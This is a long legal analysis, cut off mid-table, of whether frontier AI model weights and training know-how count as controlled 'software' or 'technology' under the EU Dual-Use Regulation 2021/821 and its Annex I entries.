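# Model weights as controlled items under the EU Dual-Use Regulation 2021/821

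## Model weights and how EU dual-use export control works

Regulation (EU) 2021/821, the EU Dual-Use Regulation, requires exporters to get permission before sending certain civilian goods, software and technology out of the EU, because armies, weapons programmes or repressive governments could also use them. It covers drones, machine tools, encryption products, some viruses and a grade of very strong steel. It replaced a 2009 regulation and applies directly in every Member State. Whether it also covers the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, depends partly on whether the export is the trained model itself, which is a file of numbers, or the knowledge of how to make one.

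### What weights are

When someone uses a language model, a program turns their text into numbers, combines these with a very large set of stored numbers, layer after layer, and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The stored numbers are the model's weights, also called parameters. They start out random, so at first the model produces gibberish. During training, the developer runs a huge body of text through the model in batches. After each batch, an optimisation procedure shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the correct continuation more probable. After weeks or months of training on thousands of specialised chips, the weights hold the model's abilities, and the developer stores them as a file.

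The weights file can't run without a program that lays out the model's layers and carries out the multiplications. This code is short compared with the weights and often isn't secret, because free versions are available for many common designs and an engineer who knows a model's design can write a new one. Without the weights, the code produces only meaningless output, so the weights are more valuable to a thief.

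Training data is the text, images and computer code that the optimisation procedure worked from. A model can sometimes reproduce passages of it, but the weights file does not contain the data set, and owning the data set does not give anyone the model. Producing a model from data takes chips and training know-how, meaning the unpublished methods, code, data recipes and experience that a frontier developer has built up. Some of this know-how is written down, such as a table showing the proportions in which to mix sources, but much of it is what people remember, such as why an earlier training run failed.

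Developers handle the finished file in two main ways. With closed weights, the developer keeps the file and usually sells access over the internet, so customers can send questions and receive answers without holding the model. The developer can also screen requests and cut off a customer. With open weights, the developer publishes the file for anyone to download. Once somebody else has the file, the developer loses those controls, and the new holder can train the model further so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

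A state might want to control the export of such a file for the same reason it controls other kinds of knowledge. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), non-binding guidance for research organisations, gives the standard argument for controlling knowledge as well as objects. A weapons programme that obtains a controlled machine may copy parts of it, but one that obtains the underlying technology can build as many machines as it wants. Exported technology is also almost impossible to recover, whereas an object can be sent abroad temporarily and returned.

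Anyone who holds a model's weights can make any number of perfect copies without understanding how the developer produced them, and nobody can recall those copies. The holder also avoids the cost of training the model and any restrictions on buying the chips to do so. The weights provide a base for further training, but they give only limited help with building a better model from scratch, for which know-how matters more. A government therefore has reason to care most about weights if it worries that a foreign army or criminal group will use an existing model, for example to find flaws in software, and more reason to care about know-how if it worries about a rival's ability to build its own models over the next decade.

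There are also reasons to limit controls. The legislators wanted controls that do not make European exporters, or the researchers associated with them, less competitive globally, and a developer earns less from a model it may not sell outside the EU. The security case for controls is also weaker where a comparable open-weight model can be downloaded for free.

### From an item to a licence

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) defines dual-use items as items, "including software and technology", that can serve both civil and military purposes, and includes those usable for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them. On a plain reading, an ordinary lorry meets this definition, and a general-purpose AI model very probably does too. Meeting it has no consequence on its own, since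 most items that do can be exported without a licence. Items specially designed or modified for military use generally fall under separate military lists that each Member State administers, so a model built specifically for a weapon system would raise other legal questions.

Next there has to be an export, meaning the item leaves the customs territory of the Union. For a physical object, this normally involves a customs procedure. For software and technology, it is enough to transmit them electronically to a destination outside that territory or make them available in electronic form to people there. Describing technology over the telephone can also count. In these electronic cases, the exporter is whoever decides to transmit the material or make it available. Sending a file from Paris to Warsaw is a transfer within the Union, for which the Regulation requires a licence only in narrow cases,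 chiefly for the small group of especially sensitive items in Annex IV.

Article 3 requires a licence, which the Regulation calls an authorisation, to export a dual-use item in two cases. If the item is in Annex I, the EU's common list, the exporter needs a licence whoever the customer is. If it is not, the exporter may still need one under Articles 4, 5, 9 or 10. Articles 4 and 5 depend on the intended use. Article 4 covers weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses, and Article 5 covers surveillance products intended for repression or serious violations of human rights. Articles 9 and 10 rely on national measures. Article 9 lets a Member State restrict exports of items outside Annex I for reasons of public security or human rights, according to the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Article 10 lets other Member States act on the entries on that state's list. The Commission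 publishes a compilation of these national lists for that purpose, most recently in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

These triggers put different burdens on the exporter. A company must work out for itself whether Annex I describes its product. Under Article 4, it needs a licence if the national authority informs it that the item is or may be intended for one of the stated uses. An exporter that already knows of such a use must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. Article 8 separately covers technical assistance, such as instruction, advice and training, where it relates to listed items and the same weapons or military uses are contemplated. Member States may extend that rule to unlisted items, as the consolidated text in Respectus' *EU* (2024) shows.

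A national competent authority decides whether to authorise an export. In Germany, this is the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA). The Commission maintains the common list and coordinates, but it does not license individual exports. The authority weighs international commitments, sanctions, foreign and security policy, human rights, the intended use and the risk that the item will end up with someone else. It can issue an individual authorisation, for one exporter and one recipient, or a global authorisation, which lets one exporter supply several recipients or countries. For some items and destinations, a general export authorisation already exists, and any exporter that meets its conditions may use it. A licence requirement is therefore not a ban, and refusals are rare. Member States reported 487 in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Report from the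 Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

### Annex I and the regimes behind it

Annex I is a technical catalogue of over 1,800 items, by the European Commission's count, in ten categories numbered 0 to 9. Category 0 covers nuclear items. Category 1 covers special materials, including the steel and viruses mentioned earlier, and category 2 covers machine tools and other equipment for working materials. Category 3 covers chips and other electronics, and category 4 computers. Category 5 covers telecoms and information security, which largely means encryption. Category 6 covers sensors and lasers, and category 7 navigation equipment and aircraft electronics. Category 8 covers ships and underwater vehicles, and category 9 covers aerospace and propulsion, including drones and jet engines.

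Each category has the same five sections: A for systems, equipment and components; B for test, inspection and production equipment; C for materials; D for software; and E for technology. Most entries in sections B to E depend on something in section A. Entry 6D001, for instance, covers software specially designed for developing or producing certain listed equipment, including some radar systems. A few entries stand alone, such as 7D005, which covers software that decrypts satellite navigation signals reserved for governments. This matters for AI because software or technology with no link to listed equipment is controlled only if it has a stand-alone entry.

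The European Commission's guidance for researchers uses the entry 9A012.a to explain the numbering. The 9 places the item in aerospace and propulsion, and the A in systems, equipment and components. The digits 012 show that the control comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, one of the international groups described below. The final letter covers complete drones, while related equipment and components appear elsewhere in the entry. According to AEB's *Explained*, a guide from a seller of trade-compliance software, the digits 001 to 099 are for Wassenaar controls, and each of the other sources has a block of a hundred, with the 900s for national controls.

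Classification depends on an item's technical properties, not on the customer. For example, one entry covers analogue-to-digital converters, chips that turn a signal into numbers, if they have a resolution of 16 bits or more and take over 65 million samples a second. A converter must meet both thresholds to be listed, whether it is for a hospital scanner or an army. The buyer's identity matters later, when the authority decides on the licence, or under the end-use rules for unlisted items. Words in double quotation marks in Annex I have definitions that can differ from everyday or scientific usage. The definitions of "software" and "technology" are narrower than the words suggest.

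Most of the list comes from four international export control regimes, which are informal groups of states that agree by consensus on what to control and then write those controls into their own laws. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear goods and technology. The Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and drones capable of delivering weapons of mass destruction, and the Australia Group covers materials, equipment and technology for chemical and biological weapons. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods and technologies, including computing, so it is the regime most relevant to AI. Some entries also come from a treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention.

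The Commission writes the regimes' decisions into Annex I, normally once a year, by delegated act, a regulation it adopts under a power in the main law and to which the European Parliament or the Council may object. The current version, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/2288, took effect on 20 November 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master*. It reflects decisions that three of the regimes took in 2025, as The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported. The list can therefore trail the regimes by a year or more. It also contains items on which the regimes could not agree, which form the 500-series and have numbers such as 3B501 for chipmaking equipment. The 2025 update added the first of these after all the Member States had endorsed them, as the European Studies Unit's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation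 2021/821 for 2025* explains.

### An example: one trillion weights

Suppose a company in a Member State has trained a general-purpose language model with 1 trillion parameters and has not published the weights. It stores each weight in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so the file takes up 2 terabytes. The company can round each weight to 4 bits, usually with some loss of quality, which shrinks the file to 0.5 terabytes. Either version fits on a portable drive that a traveller could carry.

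Sending the file over a network is easier still. At 10 gigabits a second, the larger version, which contains 16 trillion bits, takes about 27 minutes to transfer, and the smaller version takes under 7. Unlike a crate of machine parts, the file does not pass through customs, where an officer can check the shipment's papers against a licence. Compliance therefore begins with the company knowing that it needs a licence.

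The company wants to place a copy of the weights in a data centre outside the EU and to sell foreign customers remote access to the model. A partner abroad has asked the company's engineers to explain, over video calls, how to train a similar model. Some staff want to publish the weights. The company could need a licence through any of the following routes.

| Route | Provision | What would have to be true |
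|---|---|---|
| Common list | Article 3(1) and Annex I | An entry describes the weights or the know-how |
| Weapons or military end use | Article 4 | The item is unlisted, and the authority informs the company of a use that the article covers, or demands a licence after the company reports one |
| Surveillance end use | Article 5 | The model is an unlisted cyber-surveillance item, and the authority acts in the same way over a risk of repression or serious rights violations |
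| Technical assistance | Article 8 | The engineers' help relates to a listed item and to a use under Article 4, or national law extends the rule to unlisted items |
| The company's own Member State | Article 9 | That state controls the item by a national measure |
| Another Member State's list | Article 10 | Another state lists the item, and the company's own authority applies that entry to the export |

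## Whether weights and training know-how are "software" or "technology" under Annex I

The common list covers the trillion-parameter model's weights, or the company's know-how, only if they fall under section D ("software") or section E ("technology") of a category. The two sections use different tests and have different exceptions, so it can matter which one applies.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) defines "software" and "technology" in the version of Annex I that applied until November 2026. According to AEB, the current version updated some technical definitions, so an exporter would need to check the wording against the newer text.

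### Weights as "software"

Annex I defines "software" as one or more "programs" or 'microprograms' that are "fixed in any tangible medium of expression". A "program" is "a sequence of instructions to carry out a process", in a form that a computer can execute or that someone can convert into such a form. A 'microprogram' is a sequence of elementary instructions kept in a special storage area and triggered through a processor's instruction register, which is nothing like a weights file. The drive or server holding the weights is a tangible medium, so the dispute is about whether weights are a "program". (The Annex marks that definition for categories 1 and 7 only. But the definition of "software", which applies in every category, puts "programs" in double quotation marks, so the same meaning very probably carries over.)

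The argument against classifying weights as "software" is that they contain no instructions. The code specifies what the computer multiplies and adds, and a weight of 0.013 is one of the values it multiplies by. With the weights of another model of the same design, the computer would carry out the same steps but produce different answers.

Other definitions in the Annex also separate data from instructions. A "digital computer" can store "data or instructions" and processes the data using a stored sequence of instructions. In category 6, "user-accessible programmability" covers replacing "programs" but excludes "the setting of function controls including entry of parameters". Category 1 uses a separate term, "library", for a collection of technical information that can improve the performance of equipment that refers to it. These definitions do not address neural networks, so they are only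 indirect evidence, but they suggest that the drafters did not regard every useful file as a program.

The reply is that weights are an inseparable part of an executable program. Ordinary programs also contain constants, such as the tax rates in a tax calculator, and nobody would exclude these when deciding whether the program was software. In a neural network, the code is short and generic, and nearly all of the behaviour comes from the weights. A programmer might once have written rules for recognising a ship in a radar image, whereas training now produces weights that do the same job. Developers can also package weights and code as a single executable file. If weights were not "software", an exporter could try to avoid a control by sending the code and the weights separately.

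This reply works well for the package, because a company that sells an application with a model built into it exports "software", whatever the weights would be on their own. It works less well for a bare weights file, because the definition covers instructions that can be converted into an executable form, and adding code to a table of numbers isn't really converting it. The avoidance argument is more about what the list should cover than what it does cover, and an authority could treat the two transmissions as one export anyway. The file format may also matter, because some formats store a description of the calculations alongside the weights, while others hold only numbers and labels. On the wording alone, bare weights are probably not "software", but an authority could reasonably disagree.

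### Weights as "technology"

"Technology" means "specific information necessary" for the "development", "production" or "use" of goods. It takes the form of 'technical data' or 'technical assistance'. The Annex's examples of technical data include models, formulae, tables, blueprints and manuals. The 2025 update added algorithms to these examples, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), a change note without legal force.

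Weights fit the description of technical data easily enough. The weights of a single layer are a table of numbers, and together with the code they make up a very long formula for turning inputs into outputs. The word "models" appears alongside blueprints and diagrams and may originally have meant engineering models, but the list only gives examples. Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) concluded in a 2026 analysis that technical data could conceivably include algorithms, training data and fully trained models. The United States also treated weights as technology in its entry 4E091, which covered any value learned during training, as the National Law Review reported.

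The difficulty is that the information must be necessary for the "development", "production" or "use" of goods. "Development" covers all phases before serial production, including design, design research, and building and testing prototypes. "Production" covers manufacture, assembly, inspection and quality assurance, among other phases. "Use" covers operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing.

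Saying that weights are necessary for the "use" of the model, because nobody can operate it without them, treats the model as goods, which the Regulation distinguishes from software and technology. The Wassenaar Arrangement's definition of "technology", which SIPRI quotes, refers to "a product" instead of goods, and "a product" could more naturally include software. Some entries in section E of Annex I cover technology for software, but only where the software is itself listed.

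The weights are also not necessary for the "use" of the servers they run on, since those servers can run other programs. If an engineer uses the model to help design a jet engine, the weights are a tool, not information about the engine. But if a drone steers with a trained neural network, the network's weights are information the drone needs to operate.

A general-purpose model might also contain "technology" from its training data. Suppose a chipmaker trains a model on its unpublished production manuals, and the model can reproduce long passages of them. Anyone who receives the weights can then extract those passages, so the weights carry technical data. A developer that trains only on published text mostly avoids this problem. The classification is less clear if such a model can work out an unpublished production method when asked. Its answer might well be "technology", but it is a stretch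 to say that the weights recorded that answer before anyone asked for it.

### The General Technology Note and General Software Note

Two notes at the front of Annex I limit how sections D and E apply in categories 1 to 9. The notes and definitions also apply to the national lists in the Commission's compilation, according to Global Sanctions.

Under the first clause of the General Technology Note, Annex I controls the export of "technology" that is "required" for the "development", "production" or "use" of listed goods, according to the provisions of each category. If no listed goods are involved, the clause does not apply, however valuable or dangerous the information might be.

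The second clause keeps "required" technology under control even when it also applies to unlisted goods. A company would still need a licence for the weights that give a listed sonar its range, even if they also work in a fish finder. The clause does not extend control to general information just because somebody could apply it to a listed sonar.

The third clause exempts from control the minimum technology necessary to install, operate, maintain or repair goods that are unlisted or already have an export licence. A manufacturer with a licence to export the sonar could therefore send the customer the weights needed to repair it. It could not rely on this clause to send the data and methods it used to train the weights. The exemption does not cover four technology entries, two for materials and two for marine equipment. The last clause excludes information "in the public domain", "basic scientific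 research" and the minimum information necessary for patent applications.

The General Software Note overrides section D. It can only remove software from the list, and meeting any one of its three clauses is enough.

Clause a releases software that is generally available to the public. The supplier must sell it from stock at retail selling points, including online, without restriction, and must have designed it for users to install without substantial further support. The company's closed weights would not qualify because the company doesn't sell copies of them. Selling remote access makes only the model's answers widely available. A phone app that contains a small model and is on sale to anyone would probably qualify. The clause does not release software listed under information security in category 5.

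Clause b covers software "in the public domain". Clause c covers the minimum "object code" needed to install, operate, maintain or repair an item whose export an authority has already approved, again with an exception for information security. "Object code" is the executable form of a program, compiled by a programming system. Training doesn't compile weights from source code, so an authority might accept that weights are "software" and still deny that they are "object code". The sonar manufacturer could then send a replacement copy of the operating program without a further licence, but not the weights it depends on. Treating the weights as "technology" avoids this result, because the equivalent clause of the technology note is not limited to object code.

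Category 0, which covers nuclear items, has separate notes that are stricter in some respects. They control technology "directly associated" with listed goods, which is broader than technology "required" for them. The nuclear software note exempts only the minimum object code needed for approved items, and has no exception for retail or public-domain software. A program with a trained model built specially for a listed enrichment plant could therefore remain controlled even after its developer published it.

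### Why a general model fails where a narrow one may pass

Software entries that depend on another item usually cover software "specially designed", or "specially designed or modified", for that item. Annex I does not define "specially designed", so exporters and authorities have to apply the ordinary meaning. SIPRI's example is software that enables a specific function in a controlled item or allows it to achieve specific technical parameters. Brockmann notes that some states interpret the test more strictly than others, so two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same model.

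Annex I defines "required" as referring only to the portion of technology "peculiarly responsible for achieving or extending the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". Something can be useful, or even indispensable in a general sense, without meeting this definition. For example, a factory that makes listed lasers needs electricity and school physics, but neither is peculiarly responsible for the characteristics that put the lasers on the list.

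A 16-bit analogue-to-digital converter is listed only if it exceeds 65 million samples a second. Suppose a chipmaker has one that works reliably only up to 50 million. Its engineers, partly with the help of suggestions from the company's general-purpose model, design a version that reaches 80 million. The new design is very likely "required" technology, but the model's weights are not, because the same weights are also used to translate letters and write tax software, and no identifiable part of them is responsible for the converter's speed.

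Now suppose the engineers instead train a small neural network to correct the errors that appear at higher speeds. They build it into the old converter, which then reaches 80 million samples a second. The network's weights take the converter over the threshold, and the engineers trained them for that purpose, so there is a strong argument that the weights are "required" for the "production" of a listed item. Because the tests don't measure general capability, they could cover this network, which might have only a few thousand weights, but not a frontier model with a trillion.

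I do not think a general model counts as "required" technology, even if it is so capable that it is the only practical way to reach a listed performance level. The definition of "required" allows different goods to share the same technology, but that technology must still be peculiarly responsible for the performance of some listed item. A model that helps with almost every engineering task does not meet that test. It is also not "specially designed", since the company did not design it for any listed item.

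General models that somebody has trained further for a listed item are harder to classify. If the result counts as "software", an entry that includes the words "or modified" could cover it. If it counts as "technology", only the portion responsible for the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions is "required". Some developers leave the original weights unchanged and store the additional training in a small separate file called an adapter. The adapter might then be "required" while the original model remained unlisted. If the additional training has slightly changed every weight, no such portion can be separated, and a cautious exporter would treat the whole file as controlled.

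SIPRI's analysis suggests looking for indicators at each stage of a model's development. Basic machine-learning algorithms have so many applications that they would usually fail the "required" test, even where the finished model passed it. Raw training data is not inherently enabling either. But developers structure, label, reduce and augment the data, and these choices increasingly reflect what they want the model to do. It is easier to infer the purpose of a set of labelled sonar recordings than that of a copy of the web. Later choices, including the classifiers that sort inputs into categories, shape the trained model further. An exporter can use these indicators to assess how far the data or the model enables particular technical characteristics in a listed item.

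The method is most useful for specialised systems. Brockmann points out that many arms producers collect and label their own data, or commission a proprietary data set, which makes the system's purpose easier to establish. The method is less useful for language models, which learn mostly from unlabelled text, and Brockmann makes an exception for training methods that use large unlabelled data sets. For these models, the smaller, more deliberately chosen data sets from the later stages of training would probably be better evidence.

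Brockmann also proposes using the same characteristics to judge whether a model could help to violate human rights or humanitarian law. Licensing authorities can sensibly consider that risk, but it does not show that an item meets an Annex I description. Brockmann accepts that the indicators cannot replace a traditional assessment of the item, and that off-the-shelf models may end up in sensitive military systems they were not designed for. He thinks controlling every widely applicable model would seriously disrupt AI development and trade, and he recommends that states publish guidance on how they interpret both tests.

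### Training know-how

Know-how takes the form of "technology" more clearly than weights do. A written training procedure or a table of data proportions is 'technical data'. What engineers explain from memory on video calls is closer to 'technical assistance', whose examples include "skills, training, working knowledge and consulting services". (Article 8's rule on technical assistance is separate.) The training code is plainly a "program", so it is "software".

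The know-how fails at the next step, for much the same reason as the weights. It is information for developing a model. Training resembles "development" more than "production" because it creates the first working copy, and making further copies takes no special knowledge. But a general-purpose model is neither goods nor the subject of a listed software entry, so the know-how is not "required" for any listed item. The training code fails as well, because it is specially designed to produce an unlisted model.

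Know-how about hardware comes closer to being controlled "technology". Annex I lists some advanced computing chips, and the 2026 update added more related circuits and electronic assemblies, as The Brussels Times reported. An engineer who explains how to keep thousands of listed chips working together is giving information about the "use" of goods, but most of it would not be "required", because the chips' controlled performance comes from their design and manufacture. A better way to recover from a crashed training run, for example, does not change that performance. Advice on designing the chips, or on combining them into a computer that itself crosses a listed threshold, would need a more careful look.

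The result can also change with what the partner abroad wants to train. If the engineers explained how to produce the error-correcting network for the converter, they would be sharing information for making a listed item reach its controlled speed. General explanations, such as how an optimisation procedure works, would still fall outside "required", but explanations of which errors to measure and how to train the network to correct them might fall within it. An exporter therefore has to assess the parts of the instruction separately, and engineers who answer questions as they arise may not notice when they move from general explanations to information that might be "required".

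### Open weights, papers and basic research

Some of the company's staff want to publish the weights. If an entry covered them, the exclusion for information "in the public domain" could still exempt them from control. It applies to "technology" or "software" that has been made available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright restrictions do not prevent an item from qualifying.

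Weights that anyone may download and pass on clearly meet this definition. Many developers, however, attach conditions, such as a ban on using the model for weapons. The definition concerns restrictions on dissemination, so whether these weights meet it depends on the kind of condition.

| Terms of release | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Anyone may download, use and share the weights | In the public domain |
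| Anyone may share them, but the licence forbids certain uses | In the public domain, since the restriction is on use |
| Anyone may share them, but only with people who accept the same terms | Unclear |
| The developer approves each recipient and forbids sharing | Not in the public domain |
| Recipients may not pass them to people in certain countries | Not in the public domain |

The unclear case, where a licence makes recipients pass on its use restrictions, is probably common, because a ban on certain uses has little effect if the next recipient isn't bound by it. On a strict reading, a duty to pass on the terms restricts further dissemination. The developer could answer that its licence is a copyright licence, and that the definition disregards copyright restrictions. But copyright may not protect weights at all, since an optimisation procedure sets the numbers, not a human author. In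 that case the conditions may rest on contract alone, and the exception for copyright restrictions would not help. The developer could also argue that requiring an export licence achieves little once anyone in the world can download the file. I think an authority would probably accept weights released on these terms as public, but a company that wanted certainty would ask first or drop the condition.

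A developer would be taking a risk if it treated its own closed weights as public because someone had stolen and leaked them. The definition does not specify who must make the item available, and a thief who posts the file online places no restrictions on it. But the developer has never agreed to the release and may still be trying to have copies removed.

Publication releases from control only what the developer publishes. Free access to a chatbot does not put its weights in the public domain, and publishing the weights does not release unpublished training know-how. If a developer publishes a model and later trains a private version for a listed radar, the private version needs its own assessment. Even if the publisher charges for access and holds the copyright, a research paper releases the methods it describes, but not the details it omits. A draft shared only among colleagues under a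 duty of confidence is not yet public.

The exclusion for "basic scientific research" can cover unpublished work. It applies to experimental or theoretical work done principally to gain "new knowledge of the fundamental principles of phenomena or observable facts" and not primarily aimed at a specific practical goal. A study of why neural networks generalise to examples they have not seen could qualify, but a search for the best data mixture for a company's next product would not, even if it used the same equipment and some of the same experiments. The definition depends on the purpose of the work and does not mention universities, so work in a company laboratory can qualify, while a university project to improve a listed sensor may not.

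The exclusion for basic scientific research appears in the notes on technology but not in the General Software Note. A researcher who sends an unpublished account of an experiment abroad may be able to rely on it, but the code for the same experiment would need another exception if a software entry covered it. Whether weights produced in basic research are "software" or "technology" is unresolved, and the answer could decide whether the researcher needs a licence.

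## Which Annex I entries come closest to frontier AI models

The wording and thresholds here come from the European Commission's 2025 text of Annex I, except for the 2026 additions. AEB reports that the current list also changed some control parameters, so some figures here may be out of date.

The 2025 text does not define artificial intelligence, machine learning or trained models, and neither the software and technology entries for electronics nor the entries for computer equipment mention them. The additions that AEB and The Brussels Times describe for 2026 are mostly chipmaking equipment, electronics and special materials, not AI models. Two older entries use neural network terms, but for hardware. Entry 3A001.a.9 lists neural network integrated circuits, and 4A004.b lists 'neural computers'. An AI model can therefore fall under these parts of the list only through an entry written for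 something else.

Whether such an entry applies depends on what the company is exporting. For example, two entries concern chips with gate-all-around transistors, in which the part that switches the current surrounds the channel it flows through. Entry 3D006 covers design software specially designed for developing these chips and optimising their power or timing rules. A version of the company's model trained further for that job might qualify. Entry 3E505 covers the technology for making the chips, so it could cover an unpublished production recipe that a model generated. Neither entry describes the general-purpose model, even if it can help with the timing and suggest the recipe.

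### Powerful and "neural" computers

Entry 4A003.b lists digital computers with an "Adjusted Peak Performance" above 70 Weighted TeraFLOPS (WT). This measures how many trillion additions and multiplications a computer can do each second on numbers of 64 bits or more. The figure is multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for others. A server with eight vector processors that share memory, each capable of 40 trillion such operations a second, scores 8 × 40 × 0.9 = 288 WT, so the company would normally need a licence to ship it from the EU to its foreign data centre.

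The score is a poor guide to how useful a computer is for AI. Language models mostly run on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and the score doesn't count operations on those numbers. If the company switched to processors that performed only 1 trillion 64-bit operations a second but were much faster at 4-bit arithmetic, the server could run the model faster but score only 7.2 WT. The threshold also goes out of date quickly, and an earlier version of the entry set it at 29 WT.

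The weights do not affect either score. Entry 4D001 covers software specially designed or modified for developing or producing listed computers, and the company's model is not for that purpose. Entry 4E001 covers technology for developing, producing or using those computers, but the weights do not give the server its 288 WT, so they are not "required". The company might therefore need a licence to ship the server but not to send the weights that run on it.

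The engineers' advice to the partner abroad could come closer to a listed item, because training a frontier model involves linking thousands of chips. Entry 4A003.g lists equipment specially designed to combine the performance of digital computers through external links that each carry more than 2 gigabytes a second in one direction. The entry excludes internal connections and ordinary network access controllers. The engineers could be sharing controlled technology if they explained how to design listed linking equipment. But if they only explained how to divide a training run among machines the partner had already connected, little of their advice would be responsible for the speed of the links.

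The definition of 'neural computers' mentions weights. It covers devices designed or modified to mimic neurons, and distinguishes them by "their hardware capability to modulate the weights and numbers of the interconnections" between components based on previous data. Some experimental chips work roughly like this, with circuits that strengthen or weaken their own connections. The company's servers don't work this way because they keep the weights in ordinary memory and use standard processors.

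Even if the company moved its model to a listed neural computer, the weights would probably remain outside 4E001. The weights would determine what the computer did, but its circuits would let it adjust connections in hardware. Know-how for designing those circuits would fit the entry much better.

### Advanced chips and chip design

Entry 3A501, in the 500-series, covers electronic components. AEB reports that the 2026 update expanded its list of integrated circuits, and according to The Brussels Times, the new advanced computing items include chips with one or more digital processing units. Bollhalder (2026) writes in *EU-Dual-Use-Kontrollliste*, a guide for Swiss exporters, that the EU is tightening its controls on certain fields of technology every year.

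The US entry for AI chips, 3A090, also refers to integrated circuits with one or more digital processing units. It accounts for both a chip's speed and the bit length of the numbers it handles, so low-precision arithmetic counts. AEB and The Brussels Times do not give the EU's thresholds, but these matter much less for model weights than for chip exports because they describe chips.

The older entry for neural network integrated circuits, 3A001.a.9, has no performance threshold. Read literally, it might cover any chip with a section for running neural networks, including the chips in many phones. A narrower reading limits it to chips whose circuits form a neural network. The choice of reading affects chipmakers, but neither reading covers model weights, because a file of weights is not a circuit.

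Know-how about chips fits the list more easily. Entry 3E001 covers technology for developing or producing the equipment and materials in section 3A, including the chips in 3A501, but not technology for using them. It may therefore cover an explanation of how to lay out a listed chip's circuits, but it does not cover one of how to write code that runs quickly on the chip.

Entry 3E002 covers technology for developing or producing certain processor cores, the parts of a chip that carry out calculations, and can apply even where the finished chip is not listed. The core's arithmetic unit must handle at least 32 bits at a time, and the core must have one of three further features, such as the ability to produce more than four 64-bit floating-point results per cycle. The entry excludes cores made with old and relatively simple processes. If the company has designed its own AI processor, a licence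 may be needed for its engineers to explain the core to the partner, but 3E002 does not apply if they explain how to mix training data for a model that will run on the processor.

In the 2025 text, the general software entry in Section 3D, 3D001, does not cover software for designing most listed integrated circuits, and it applies to only one item in 3A501. A separate entry, 3D006, covers some software for designing circuits that use gate-all-around transistors. A specialised model would meet it only if it were specially designed both for developing such circuits and for either turning a description of a circuit's logic into a physical layout or optimising power or timing rules. A network trained only to adjust timing in gate-all-around designs, and exported with the code that runs it, would probably qualify, but a chip company's in-house assistant that answers questions about all its products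 probably would not.

Entry 3D507 covers software designed to extract layout data from electron microscope images of a chip, align the layers and reconstruct the design. Neural networks are well suited to this task. The software need only be "designed" for it, not "specially designed", so an exporter would find it harder to avoid control by arguing that a network trained for the purpose also had other uses. The company's general model can interpret images too, but nobody designed it to turn microscope images into layout files.

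### Intrusion software and code-breaking

Frontier models can find flaws in computer systems and write programs that exploit them. Annex I defines "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. The software must also extract or modify data, or change a program's normal execution so that someone else's instructions can run. The definition excludes debuggers and reverse-engineering tools.

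Entries 4A005 and 4D004 control systems and software specially designed or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software, but the list does not control intrusion software itself. A company that sells a platform for infecting laptops may therefore be exporting a listed item, while a person who travels with an infected laptop is not.

The running example's model can generate intrusion software, which is the ability 4D004 addresses. But the company designed it for general writing and reasoning, and most of the code it writes has nothing to do with intrusion, so it is very unlikely to be "specially designed" for this purpose. The words "or modified" create more risk for later versions. If the company trained a version on successful attacks, rewarded it for avoiding antivirus programs and packaged it with code that delivers the result to a target, that package would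 very probably fall under 4D004, whether or not the weights alone would.

It is less clear whether the entry covers a version changed only so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. If the company removed refusals on every subject, it would be difficult to call this a modification for generating intrusion software. If it removed only the refusals about hacking, for a customer that wanted exploits, the modification would have much the same purpose as the one the entry describes. An authority would then have a good argument for control, even though the model's underlying abilities had not changed.

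Entry 4E001.c covers technology for the "development" of intrusion software. Unlike the entry for computer technology, it contains neither the phrase "according to the General Technology Note" nor the word "required". This weakens an exporter's argument that the entry covers only information peculiarly responsible for some controlled performance. The information must still be "specific" and "necessary" for developing intrusion software. An explanation of how to bypass a particular protection could meet that test, but the weights of a general-purpose model fit it poorly. This entry is still probably the most likely on the list to cover such a model as "technology", though only on a strained reading.

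4E001 has two exemptions for technology in this area, so that security work can continue across borders. "Vulnerability disclosure" means identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, to resolve it. "Cyber incident response" means exchanging necessary information about an incident with those responsible for dealing with it. If the company's model finds a flaw in a program that a team in Canada maintains, the company can send the team a report with the technical details needed for a fix, without a licence under 4E001.

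The exemptions do not apply to software under 4D004, so the company could not rely on the defensive purpose alone if it sent the same team a specialised attack model for finding more flaws. Selling details of the flaw to a broker would not be vulnerability disclosure, because a broker is not responsible for fixing the program.

Code-breaking raises a similar problem in category 5. Entry 5A004 lists equipment designed or modified to defeat cryptographic mechanisms and obtain keys, passwords or readable text. Entry 5D002 includes software that performs or simulates the functions of that equipment. The word "performs" covers what software does regardless of why it was made, so it supports control more readily than "specially designed". If a model could reliably recover encrypted messages, an authority might say that it performs such a function.

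The entry covers functions designed to defeat cryptography. A general model that works through a cipher on request uses the same abilities it would use on a crossword or a tax problem, so it probably falls outside the entry. A version trained to recover keys from measurements of a chip's power consumption would very probably be covered, at least when exported with its code, and the know-how for training it might be too.

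The program around the weights needs a separate check because a general note in Annex I requires exporters to consider information security functions under category 5 even when they are part of another product. If the company's package encrypts users' data, it could be a listed item for that reason unless an exemption applies. AEB also reports that the 2026 update added "certain libraries" in the field of information security. These are most likely collections of cryptographic code, not the machine-learning libraries that developers use to build models.

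### Biological, chemical, nuclear and missile technology

A developer might worry more that its model could teach someone about weapons of mass destruction. Annex I controls much of the relevant knowledge, but does so by linking it to particular materials and equipment.

| Field | Examples of listed items | Main technology entries | Information they could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
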